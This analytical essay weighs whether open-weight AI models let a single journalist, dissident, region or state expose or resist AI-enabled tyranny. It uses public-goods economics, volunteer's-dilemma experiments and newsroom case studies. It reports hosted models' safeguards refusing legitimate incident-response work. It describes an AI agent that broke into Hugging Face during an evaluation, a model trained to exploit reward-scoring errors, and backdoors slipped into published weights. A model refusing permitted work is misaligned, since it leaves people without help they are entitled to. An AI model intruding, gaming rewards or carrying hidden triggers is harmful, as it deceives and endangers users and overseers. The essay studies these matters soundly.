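# Can one capable defender check AI-enabled tyranny?

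## The question: does protection from tyranny take many defenders or one?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the provider can monitor those requests, refuse some of them or cut a user off. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their most capable models this way. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

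Whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models depends partly on how one compares two dangers. One is that criminals or terrorists might use a model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. The other is AI-enabled tyranny, in which a few people seize or abuse state power by using AI for surveillance, censorship, force or administration. Supporters of release argue that open models offer some protection against tyranny because they leave powerful AI in many hands. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper lists among their benefits that they "diffuse power and influence". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety,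 who may work at the frontier.

### The argument against release

Opponents of releasing open models commonly argue that one person can do great harm with such a model, while protection from tyranny takes many people. A tyrant commands police, courts and an army, which a single citizen with a language model cannot match, so large numbers of people would have to use the models together to force a ruler to give way. On this view, harm from release is close to certain, because among millions of people with a copy, someone will want to cause it, while protection is doubtful because it depends on mass cooperation that may never come.

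The first half of this claim has considerable support. Anyone with the skill can retrain a downloaded model to remove its maker's restrictions, and no provider monitors its use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that oversight of open models depends on users being transparent, which malicious users will not be. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that a single misuse could turn public opinion against open release and end it altogether. One person's misuse would then have harmed the public and also deprived later defenders of newer models.

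The second half rests on an assumption about how separate people's efforts combine. Economists have terms for this that help show where the assumption enters.

### Four ways in which contributions combine

A public good is a benefit that everyone shares, whoever contributed to it. Economists traditionally assumed that its level is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under the best-shot rule, the largest one does. The economist Todd Sandler included a fourth rule, the threshold, in a longer list he presented at the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023).

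In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian explains Hirshleifer's three rules with a city under attack. Under summation, the city has one wall whose strength depends on the total effort of its builders. Under weakest link, the wall is uneven, and its lowest point decides whether the attackers get in. Under best shot, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. One could add a threshold good, such as a wall that is useless until enough builders have closed the ring. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people.

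| Rule | Level of the shared benefit | Ordinary example | Example in resisting a tyrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Dykes around an island: the sea comes in over the lowest | A secret network, which one informer can betray |
| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | A cure for a disease: one laboratory's success serves everybody | One published proof of an abuse |
| Summation | x₁ + … + xₙ | Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions | Evasion of a censor, household by household |
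| Threshold | Nothing until k people contribute, then the whole benefit | A petition that forces a vote once enough citizens sign | A general strike that halts the government |

In these terms, opponents of release treat safety from misuse as a weakest-link good, since the least restrained holder of a model sets the level of safety, and they treat protection from tyranny as a summation or threshold good. The objection is that protection from tyranny may be a best-shot good. If so, each extra copy of a model adds some chance of a misuser and some chance of a defender who could prevent tyranny alone, and the argument depends on how large the two chances are.

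In Varian's model, person i values success at vᵢ and has a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort xᵢ. The probability of success, P, rises with combined effort F, so the person's expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ. Under the best-shot rule, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines how safe everyone is. If costs differ from person to person, adding people makes the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the newcomers may include someone with a lower ratio than anyone before. It makes the system more reliable under summation, which in his model works out the same as best shot, because they may include someone with a higher ratio. Wider release of an AI model would therefore worsen the misuse problem and ease the tyranny problem.

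Even under summation, Varian finds that one person makes all the effort, because his model does not limit how much a single person can do. Summation alone therefore does not imply that protection takes many people. The opponents of release also need the premise that no single defender can supply enough. That is plainly true of a journalist trying to outweigh an army by herself, but much less clear for a foreign state.

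A task that one person can do may be done by nobody, which is a problem for the view that one defender is enough. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods even more than ordinary summed ones. Suppose that exposing a secret police programme is worth 10 to each of a million citizens, but whoever does it runs a risk of prison that is as bad as losing 1,000. Exposure is worth 10 million to the country, yet no citizen who considers only his own interest will attempt it. Hirshleifer thought that weakest-link conditions explain why disasters bring out so much unselfishness, since survival may then depend on each person doing his duty. A best-shot emergency doesn't put that pressure on anyone, because each person can suppose that somebody else will act. The case for the lone defender can still hold if someone has a far stronger stake or conviction than most people, or unusually little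 to lose by acting, such as a reporter whose career would be made by the story or an exile beyond the reach of the police.

Some uses of an open model fall outside all four rules. On Hirshleifer's island, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest dyke. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander could build a dyke around his own land. Similarly, a dissident who runs a model at home to translate banned articles benefits whatever her neighbours do, but the ruler's power over them is unchanged. Such benefits are not evidence that one defender can check a tyranny.

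### What AI changes about tyranny

Rulers have always needed many people to read letters, follow suspects, staff checkpoints and, in the worst case, shoot. Any of those people may refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter, and a ruler who loses enough of them loses power. AI may reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Software that transcribes calls, recognises faces and ranks suspects could do the work of many informers and clerks, and armed drones could do some of the work of soldiers. It is uncertain how many people these tools will replace.

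One version of the worry concerns AI companies themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a company uses its most advanced systems internally, mainly to speed up its own AI research, and pulls ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing. They think this could let power build up undetected and could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use AI internally.

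If AI does reduce a ruler's need for people, protection becomes harder both for many defenders and for one. Mass refusal has less force when the ruler depends on fewer of those refusing. A lone outsider has to discover more without help, because fewer insiders know about an abuse and could reveal it.

### Four possible defenders and two separate claims

A defender is a person, group, region or state that tries to expose or resist such abuse. For example, a journalist can investigate and publish. A dissident network can collect evidence inside the country and get it past the censors. A region governed by the opposition has officials, a budget and sometimes its own police and courts. A rival state has intelligence services and armed forces, and may have its own AI models.

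Open weights matter most to the first two. Neither could train a capable model, and a hosted model's provider can cut them off, either under government pressure or because its general safety rules block them by accident. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face turned to an open model after a hosted one's safeguards accidentally blocked its investigation of a break-in, The Indian Express reported.

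The objection to the argument against release is that one success by one of these four may be enough to expose or deter a tyrant. People who make this objection usually treat two claims as one: that one defender can find an abuse and publish the proof, and that one defender can stop the abuse. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a newspaper may print conclusive documents about surveillance cameras that are still running a year later.

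The two claims also fall under different rules. Finding and publishing looks like a best-shot good, because once one person has posted the documents, copies cost almost nothing and nobody needs to find them again. It can still fail if the abuse is too well hidden for any lone defender, or if the ruler silences everyone who knows. Stopping an abuse is usually closer to a threshold good, since judges, voters, soldiers, suppliers or foreign governments have to act on what they have learned, and if only a few do, they may be punished without achieving anything. The exception is a rival state or a strong region, which may be able to punish the ruler on its own. Varian's paper ends with a short treatment of an attacker who spends effort to make the defence fail. The result depends on which side has the lower cost relative to its stake, and a ruler whose freedom or life depends on staying in office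 has a very large stake.

Deterrence falls between the two claims. A ruler who expects exposure may never begin the abuse, in which case one credible defender has protected everyone without publishing anything. But he will hold back only if exposure would hurt him, and when the defender is a journalist or a dissident network, that again depends on what other people would do with the news.

### The open-weights debate of July and August 2026

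In July 2026 the dispute over release became a dispute over American policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking Washington to hold back. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, still without Anthropic. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders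 need models comparable to those of attackers, and that a few closed models are "single points of failure". The defenders they have in mind are cybersecurity teams, and the control they want to protect is mostly a customer's control over its data and its choice of supplier. They do not discuss a government that turns AI on its own citizens.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's site. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. Tyranny is his primary concern, and he thinks open weights are irrelevant to it, since the most dangerous model may be one that China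 trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. His remedies are chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He does not discuss whether someone inside or outside such a state could use an open model to expose the secret one. Scott Alexander, who declared himself neutral in August in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, comes closer to that question. He writes that open models could determine whether people enter an AI future as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". He would still not spend effort on a ban, because he expects misuse to begin with small disasters that would prompt governments to act, though he admits that AI might improve too fast for bioterrorism to give such a warning. He is also reassured that the best closed models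 are about six months ahead of the best open one, which would give time to prepare for a dangerous release. But that gap would also put a lone defender at a disadvantage against a government with the newer model.

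## The probability that at least one defender acts

Nobody can tell in advance which holder of an open model will expose an abuse of power, and most will never try. Relying on a lone defender therefore means relying on the number of holders, which may be very large even though each one's chance of success may be tiny.

### Many small chances

Let q be the probability that any one holder succeeds, and n the number of holders. Each holder fails with probability 1 − q. If the outcomes are independent, so that one holder's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds:

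P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The same formula gives the probability that at least one holder causes a catastrophe, with q now the probability that any given holder does so. If one defender is enough, the asymmetry between misuse and protection therefore disappears.

Suppose that a government secretly uses AI to pick out people for detention, and that each holder has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of proving it. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are invented. With 1,000 holders, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The expected number of successes is one, but the probability is below 100% because sometimes several holders succeed and sometimes none does. With 10,000 holders, the probability rises to about 99.995%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/q holders, where q is each holder's chance of success. In this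 example, that is about 3,000 holders.

Suppose one success is not enough. With 10,000 holders, the expected number of successes is ten, the chance of at least ten is about 54%, and the chance of at least 20 is about 0.3%.

| Successes needed | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders | 100,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99.995% | practically certain |
| 10 | about one in ten million | 54% | practically certain |
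| 20 | practically nil | 0.3% | practically certain |
| 100 | practically nil | practically nil | 51% |

In the middle column, the probability falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of successes required rises from one to 20, even though the holders are the same. Two people who agree on every fact about open models can therefore disagree completely about how useful the models are against a tyrant, if one assumes that a single exposure is enough and the other assumes that it takes dozens.

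More holders can make up for a higher requirement. If each holder succeeds with probability q = 0.001, a 95% chance of 20 successes takes about 28,000 holders, roughly nine times as many as a 95% chance of one. For large requirements, the number of holders needed is close to the requirement divided by q. If a ruler gives way only when 100,000 people each manage some act of resistance, the country needs about 100 million holders at the same q, which is more than the population of most countries. That calculation is too pessimistic for a strike or a mass protest, which people join partly because others have joined.

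Holders also differ in their chance of success. An experienced investigator or a clerk in the right ministry may have a chance far above one in a thousand, while most people have none. For a given average, these differences raise the probability that at least one holder succeeds. In the extreme case, if one holder among a thousand is sure to succeed and the other 999 cannot, the average is still 0.001, but the probability of a success is 100% instead of the 63% that equal chances would give. So the number of downloads matters less than whether the model reaches the few people who are in a position to use it.

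### When holders fail together

A ruler can make many holders fail at once. Suppose that the government shuts down the internet with probability s, and that a shutdown stops every holder. Then

P(at least one) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

which can never exceed 1 − s. If s is 20%, 10,000 holders have an 80% chance, and so do ten million. Arresting defenders one by one is a different problem for the ruler, because the cost of doing so rises with their number.

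A downloaded model keeps working during an internet shutdown. Its holder can go on sorting documents at home but can't publish what she finds until the connection returns, so a short shutdown may only delay exposure. Therefore, s should be the probability of a shutdown that lasts until exposure no longer makes a difference. Holders abroad may be unaffected if the evidence has already reached them.

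A hosted model adds another shock of this kind, because the provider can cut off every user on the same day. Open weights remove this risk, which may be their clearest advantage for journalists and dissidents.

Uncertainty about q limits the result in the same way as a shutdown. The figure of one in a thousand is a guess about how much evidence the abuse leaves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detention programme leaves traces, which each holder has a one in 500 chance of finding, and a 50% chance that it leaves none. The average chance per holder is still one in a thousand, but 10,000 holders now have a 50% chance of at least one success. Adding holders cannot raise that further, because there may be no traces to find. AI may make a programme without traces more likely by reducing the number of insiders who could leak.

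Holders also copy one another. Many of them will download the same popular model and follow the same published guide to, say, identifying social media accounts that the state runs. If the state's engineers learn how to defeat the guide, everyone who follows it fails. Suppose that any given method has a 50% chance of working, and that where it works, each holder who uses it succeeds with probability 0.001. If all holders share one method, the chance of at least one success is about 50%, whether there are ten thousand of them or a million. If 10,000 holders are divided equally among five unrelated methods, the chance rises to about 94%. Open weights make such variety possible because holders can retrain a model in their own ways, while users of a hosted model can adapt it only as far as the provider allows. But most people probably use a popular tool without modifying it, so a large number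 of downloads may amount to only a few separate attempts.

To succeed, a defender has to find the abuse, publish the proof and move other people to act. If a holder has a 1% chance of finding the abuse, a 50% chance of publishing what she has found and a 20% chance of moving others with what she has published, her chance of success is 0.001, the value of q in the original example. Better tools for finding abuse raise q only in proportion to the chance of finding it. If an open model makes a holder ten times as likely to find the abuse, q also rises tenfold, but only if publishing and persuading stay as easy as before.

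Multiplying the step probabilities separately for each holder assumes that each holder's chance of success at every step is independent of the others'. That is roughly true of finding an abuse, but much less true of moving others to act, since every defender appeals to the same voters, judges and officers. Suppose there is a single 20% chance that the country will respond to proof of this abuse, whoever publishes it. Then 10,000 holders are practically certain to produce a published proof, but the chance of a response is 20%, where the original formula gave 99.995% from the same three step probabilities. Applying the at-least-one formula to the whole chain therefore overstates the chance that the abuse is stopped.

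Different people can also take different steps. If 100 holders each have to do every step alone, the chance that at least one both finds the abuse and publishes it is about 39% on the figures above. If anyone who finds it can hand the proof to an editor abroad who is sure to publish, the chance rises to about 63%.

### Waiting for someone else

All this treats q as the same however many holders there are, but people who know that others could act may leave it to them. The sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for a whole group. Each member does better by free riding if somebody else volunteers, but if everyone free-rides, everyone loses. He connected this outcome with what the psychologists Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to help less when other people are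 present.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the mathematics. Each of n people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone receives a benefit b. Each volunteer pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. A volunteer is sure of b − c. Someone who waits gets b if any of the other n − 1 people volunteers. Suppose that everyone volunteers with the same probability p. Nobody has a reason to change that probability only if volunteering and waiting are equally attractive:

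b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

This simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. In equilibrium, each person faces the same chance, c/b, that all the others do nothing, whatever the size of the group. The chance that the whole group does nothing is (c/b) raised to the power n/(n − 1), which rises towards c/b as the group grows. If c is half of b, at least one person acts 75% of the time in a group of two, about 65% in a group of three and about 50% in a group of a hundred.

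Suppose that ten of the 10,000 holders in the original example could prove the abuse if they tried, and that each would lose half as much by trying as they would gain from exposure. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one of the ten acts is about 54%. With ten times as many holders, about a hundred would be capable, and the chance would fall to about 50%.

Real people volunteer far more than this. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of volunteering of either 5 or 8 euros. In the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest group at the higher cost, 18% of people volunteered, compared with an equilibrium probability of about 0.2%. She had only one group of 39 and one of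 about 100 at each cost, so the result for any one of these groups could be luck, but the high rate of individual volunteering is very unlikely to be. If ten capable holders each acted independently with a probability of 20%, close to the rate in her larger groups at the lower cost, the chance that at least one would act would be about 89%.

Other experiments that Kopányi-Peuker reviews mostly agree. Goeree and colleagues (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 people play the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, consistent with the bystander effect, but larger groups were still more likely to have at least one volunteer. Darley and Latané's experiment could not have shown the second result, because each of their groups contained only one real subject and the rest were the experimenters' assistants.

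Waiting can also mean acting late. Babcock and colleagues (2017) gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that benefited all three. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in two-thirds of those the investment came in the last moments. Unlike these players, who could see the clock, a reporter who holds back a story in the hope that somebody else will take the risk doesn't know when it will be too late.

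Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether the way contributions combine affects free riding. They compared weakest-link, summation and best-shot goods, with subjects choosing either in sequence or simultaneously by sealed bid. The sequential games strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's expectation that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Under sealed bids, subjects made only partial progress towards the theory's ideal.

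In the best-shot version, one player chooses how many units of the good to provide, and a second player sees that choice before making her own. Both then benefit from whichever amount is larger. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, give the payoffs from a later experiment by Prasnikar and Roth. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player and each further unit five cents less, while each unit costs its provider 82 cents, so it is worth providing up to four units. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best to provide four units, which leaves her with 42 cents and gives him $3.70. If he provides anything, she does best to provide nothing, so he should provide nothing. Under a weakest-link rule with the same payoffs, where both benefit from the smaller amount, he would do best to provide four units, knowing that she would match them, and each would earn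 42 cents.

Duffy and Feltovich, in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, report that Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot results largely matched this prediction, although the subjects had not been told that both players had the same payoffs. Prasnikar and Roth gave some of their subjects this information. According to Roth and Erev, every first mover in the informed group learned to provide nothing within ten rounds, each played against a new opponent. By the tenth round, the most common outcome was for the first mover to provide nothing and the second to buy all four units.

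This is heavy free riding, but somebody still paid for the good in that outcome. The second mover accepted about a ninth of what the other player earned, when she could have left both of them with nothing by giving up only 42 cents. People often refuse similarly lopsided offers when one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the division for both. A dissident who knew that exposure depended on her alone might, like the second mover, act despite the unfairness.

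The second mover had the advantage of knowing that nobody was left to act after her. Defenders are usually closer to the sealed-bid game, since a reporter doesn't know whether a competitor has the same documents, and people who investigate a dangerous government keep their work secret to stay safe. That secrecy also prevents each of them from learning that nobody else is working on the story.

Someone can settle in advance which defender should act. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that goods close to the best-shot type typically have several equilibria, so theory alone does not determine who provides the good. They also find that in some best-shot games, payments from some players to others can leave everyone better off and settle who provides it. Readers who pay a newsroom to investigate the government do something similar. They give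 particular people a reason to act, and everyone else can see who those people are. A paid job investigating may matter as much to a lone defender as having an open model.

The stakes in these experiments are far lower than those of resisting a tyrant. Even at the higher cost, a volunteer in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment earned 2 euros more than if nobody had volunteered. An ordinary citizen for whom exposing wrongdoing isn't worth the risk of prison isn't in a volunteer's dilemma. The game applies only to the few with a larger stake, so the formula should use their number, which may be very small. Acting together can reduce the risk. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) presents a model in which the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. If that cost is low enough, larger groups can be more likely to succeed. Several newspapers that publish the same leak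 on the same morning may be in that position, if the government can't realistically prosecute them all.

### From thousands of holders to millions

If one defender is enough and q is about one in a thousand, protection from tyranny is a weak reason for releasing a model to the whole world. Ten thousand holders already give a 99.995% chance that at least one acts, and increasing that to ten million holders adds less than 0.005 percentage points. The risk of misuse may keep growing over the same range. If one holder in ten million would use the model to cause a catastrophe, the chance of having at least one such holder is about 0.1% with 10,000 holders and about 63% with ten million. The more supporters of release think a single holder can do, the fewer copies their argument requires, so an opponent could propose giving the model to a few thousand chosen journalists and researchers instead.

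The supporters can reply that q is probably much lower than one in a thousand, because hardly anyone is close enough to a particular abuse to expose it. If q is one in a million, 10,000 holders have a 1% chance of at least one success, and ten million have a 99.995% chance. Almost all the protection then comes from wide release. But if the chance of misuse per holder is also one in a million, ten million copies make both a successful defence and a catastrophe practically certain, and the question is whether the defender's success outweighs the catastrophe.

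Nobody has measured either probability. Both are likely to rise as models improve, since a model that is better at finding patterns in leaked procurement records is probably also better at finding flaws in a hospital's software. A government whose model is more advanced than the public's may be able to hide its abuses better, which would lower the defenders' q without lowering the chance of misuse. Because the chance that at least one defender acts depends on n multiplied by q, ten times as many holders can make up for a q ten times smaller, but no number can make up for a q of zero.

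Additional users help most when they differ from the existing ones. Another thousand users in the capital, with the same model and the same guide, add very little if there are already 10,000 there. A thousand in a neighbouring country would still be able to act during a shutdown that silenced the rest. A few in the province where the police run the detention centre might be far more likely than anyone else to learn about it, and they would be hard to identify beforehand.

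## What one defender can do with a downloadable model

A defender's chance of exposing an abuse depends partly on what the model can do for her and partly on whether she can use it without giving herself away. Suppose a clerk works in a province where the police run a secret detention centre. She has copied 4,000 pages of transport orders and wants to know which of them concern prisoners. If she uses a hosted model, every page goes to a company's servers, but she can run an open model on her laptop with the internet disconnected, so the pages stay there.

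### What a provider can see, refuse or withdraw

Providers usually promise paying customers not to train new models on their data. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, an essay for newsrooms, points out that the data still reaches the provider's servers, which may keep logs of it for a long time. An employee could read the logs, and a court could order the provider to hand them over. The clerk's account would also link the transport orders to her name or bank card.

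Encryption only partly protects requests sent to a provider. In 2025 Microsoft found that someone watching the encrypted traffic can sometimes work out the topic of a conversation if the model streams its answer. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Uncovers 'Whisper Leak' Attack* (2025) gives the example of a state agency with access to an internet provider. A local model sends no such traffic. According to mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025), open models let people work with private data without sharing it with third parties. The British charity uses a fine-tuned version of Meta's open model Llama on correspondence from WhatDoTheyKnow, its freedom-of-information request site.

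Running a model locally moves the risk to the defender's own machine. The police can seize a laptop or infect it with spyware, and a careless set-up may let strangers in. Researchers at the cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models that people run on their own computers. They warned that hackers could take over such machines and use them to send spam or spread disinformation (reported in Carrier Management, 2026). A model on a disconnected laptop is safe from that, but one on a server shared by a small newsroom's reporters may not be.

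A provider can also change or withdraw a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI reversed an update to that model in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues count this lack of control as a safety problem, but it also protects a reporter from losing the model on a government's order.

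### The Hugging Face intrusion

A provider's safeguards can block a defender's requests when the material in them looks like an attacker's. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the response team first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to leading hosted models for analysis. The events included real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

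The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure and used it to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or credentials left its systems. The intrusion came from an American company, OpenAI (2026), which announced on 21 July that it had happened during an evaluation of its models.

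This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can lock out a legitimate defender at the worst moment, but weaker evidence of how much the open model contributed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, or has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long a provider would take to lift the block. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable open model tested and ready before they need one.

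Hugging Face was also in a far better position than a dissident facing a state. It had expert staff, powerful computers and outside forensic specialists, and it could report the break-in to the police. Once its team understood the intrusion, the company could end it by closing the hole and replacing the credentials, without persuading anyone else to act. The clerk can do nothing comparable about the detention centre, and the police are the people she is hiding from. But she could face the same kind of refusal, because a request for help with photographs of torture, or with the code of spyware found on her phone, may well set off similar safeguards.

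The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that American models had failed an American company and a Chinese model had worked. For a lone defender, the country her model comes from matters less than whether some country keeps publishing good ones, which is part of the topic of rival states.

### Sorting leaked files

Investigative reporters have used models on their own machines mainly to sort material that a source had given them. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained hundreds of hours of recordings from the state's investigation of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The files were disorganised and not clearly labelled, and some were very distressing to watch. ProPublica used self-hosted open-source software to transcribe the recordings and help classify them, so reporters could match related files and reconstruct the day, including the shortcomings of the police response.

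The Lviv Media Forum describes a search for missing Ukrainian children in Russia's federal adoption database. The team used DeepFace, an open-source face recognition library, to compare about 1,000 photographs with about 40,000 Russian records, or about 40 million pairs. The software returned three possible matches for each child, and the editors hired people to check every one. Since normally only one of the three could be the right child, at least two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong. That would be a poor success rate for a finished product, but the software was very good as a filter because it left the checkers three records per child instead of 40,000. It is harder to establish how often the software missed a child who was in the database, because nobody has a complete list of the abducted children to check the results against.

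Other newsrooms work the same way. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, reports that some use models to pick out passports in leaked files and then discard the false positives by hand. This check does not catch passports the model missed. An engineer at The Markup (2024), an American news site, adopted the rule "Run locally and verify". The local models were slower and less capable than hosted ones, but they could extract text from PDFs and transcribe audio on a three-year-old laptop.

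Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, measured the errors. They tested three small open models on two document collections, using a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. The first collection was 64 articles and reports on AI's environmental impact. The second, which was closer to an investigation, was 292 legal filings, permits, letters and other documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, from a public archive. The model first summarised the collection and planned several lines of search. It then carried out each search in turn and wrote a report on it, with a reference to the exact passage behind every claim. Finally, it graded the reports and merged the good ones into a briefing. A full run took two to three hours.

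The researchers found that the cited passages supported between 92% and 100% of the individual claims in the reports, depending on the model and the collection. They also scored hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up, giving one point for a minor one, two for a major one and three for a critical one. The table gives the average score per report.

| Model | Size (parameters) | 64 documents on AI and the environment | 292 documents on the golf course |
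|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 8.57 | Too little memory to run |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 22.50 | 1.50 |

GPT-OSS did badly on the first collection because it kept referring to documents and facts that its search had not found. Hagar and colleagues think it was drawing on its training data, which probably included a lot about AI and the environment and little about a Scottish golf course. If they are right, small models may be more reliable on secret files than on public ones, because secret files are not in their training data. Two collections are too few to be sure.

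Two of the other results are worse for a lone defender. When Qwen, the most reliable of the three, merged its golf-course reports into a briefing, it added two severe hallucinations and a false reference that were in none of the reports. A newsroom would probably catch these, because somebody would look up each reference before printing it. The models also focused on the main themes of the golf-course documents, such as building plans and permits, and passed over less prominent material, which is often where evidence of a crime is found. The clerk's orders, for example, may include only three pages about a bus that came back empty, with the rest mostly about fuel and tyres.

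Real leaks are also much larger. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and the German broadcaster NDR spent over eight months working with 24 media partners on more than 134,000 files from the intelligence services of Bashar al-Assad's Syria. The collection was about 460 times as large as the golf-course one. If computing time grew in proportion, the same laptop would need five to eight weeks, which one patient person could manage. But the partners also consulted experts and interviewed families whose relatives had disappeared, which a model cannot do for her. Their work documented Assad's rule, but it came out after he had fallen, too late to restrain him.

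In all these cases, people obtained the material first and the model helped them read it. A local model therefore mainly helps someone who already has files or can collect public records. It does much less for a person who suspects an abuse but has no evidence.

### Auditing published weights

A company or government could abuse its power by secretly training a model to favour its own interests, for example by playing down reports of electoral fraud or by writing weaker software for its critics. If the weights are public, one researcher can look for such a bias, and anyone can check what she finds. She publishes her test questions with a hash, a short code computed from the file of weights that changes if the file is altered. Other people can then confirm that they have the same model and put the same questions to it. With a hosted model they could not be sure, because the provider can change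 the model at any time or give different customers different versions. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available.

Finding a hidden objective is difficult even with good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams, which did not know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an ordinary customer does, and failed. This is weak evidence for the value of open weights, because only one team failed and the successful teams also had the training data, which developers of open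 models rarely publish. As mySociety explains, someone with the weights, the training data and the training process could rebuild a model step by step and see what went into it. A lone researcher with a downloaded model usually has more access than the team that failed but less than the three that succeeded.

AI can do part of the searching. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the rate to 42%. One person with enough computing power could therefore do some of a team's work, though she would still fail more than half the time.

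Researchers have also found a bias in a real open model. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1. It ran the model itself so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. The model wrote insecure code for about 19% of ordinary requests, and for about 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably hadn't intended this, and that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. The difficult part of the test was thinking to mention Tibet. Anyone with enough hardware can now repeat it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a researcher needs about 430 answers to each version of the request, which is a modest amount of work.

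That difficulty is more serious if somebody has deliberately hidden the behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular name or date, and a researcher who never tries the trigger sees a normal model. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through many parties, any of whom could add one. A security service could publish its own altered version of a popular model and wait for dissidents to download it. Users can protect themselves from that by checking the hash against the original developer's, but this doesn't help if the developer added the backdoor.

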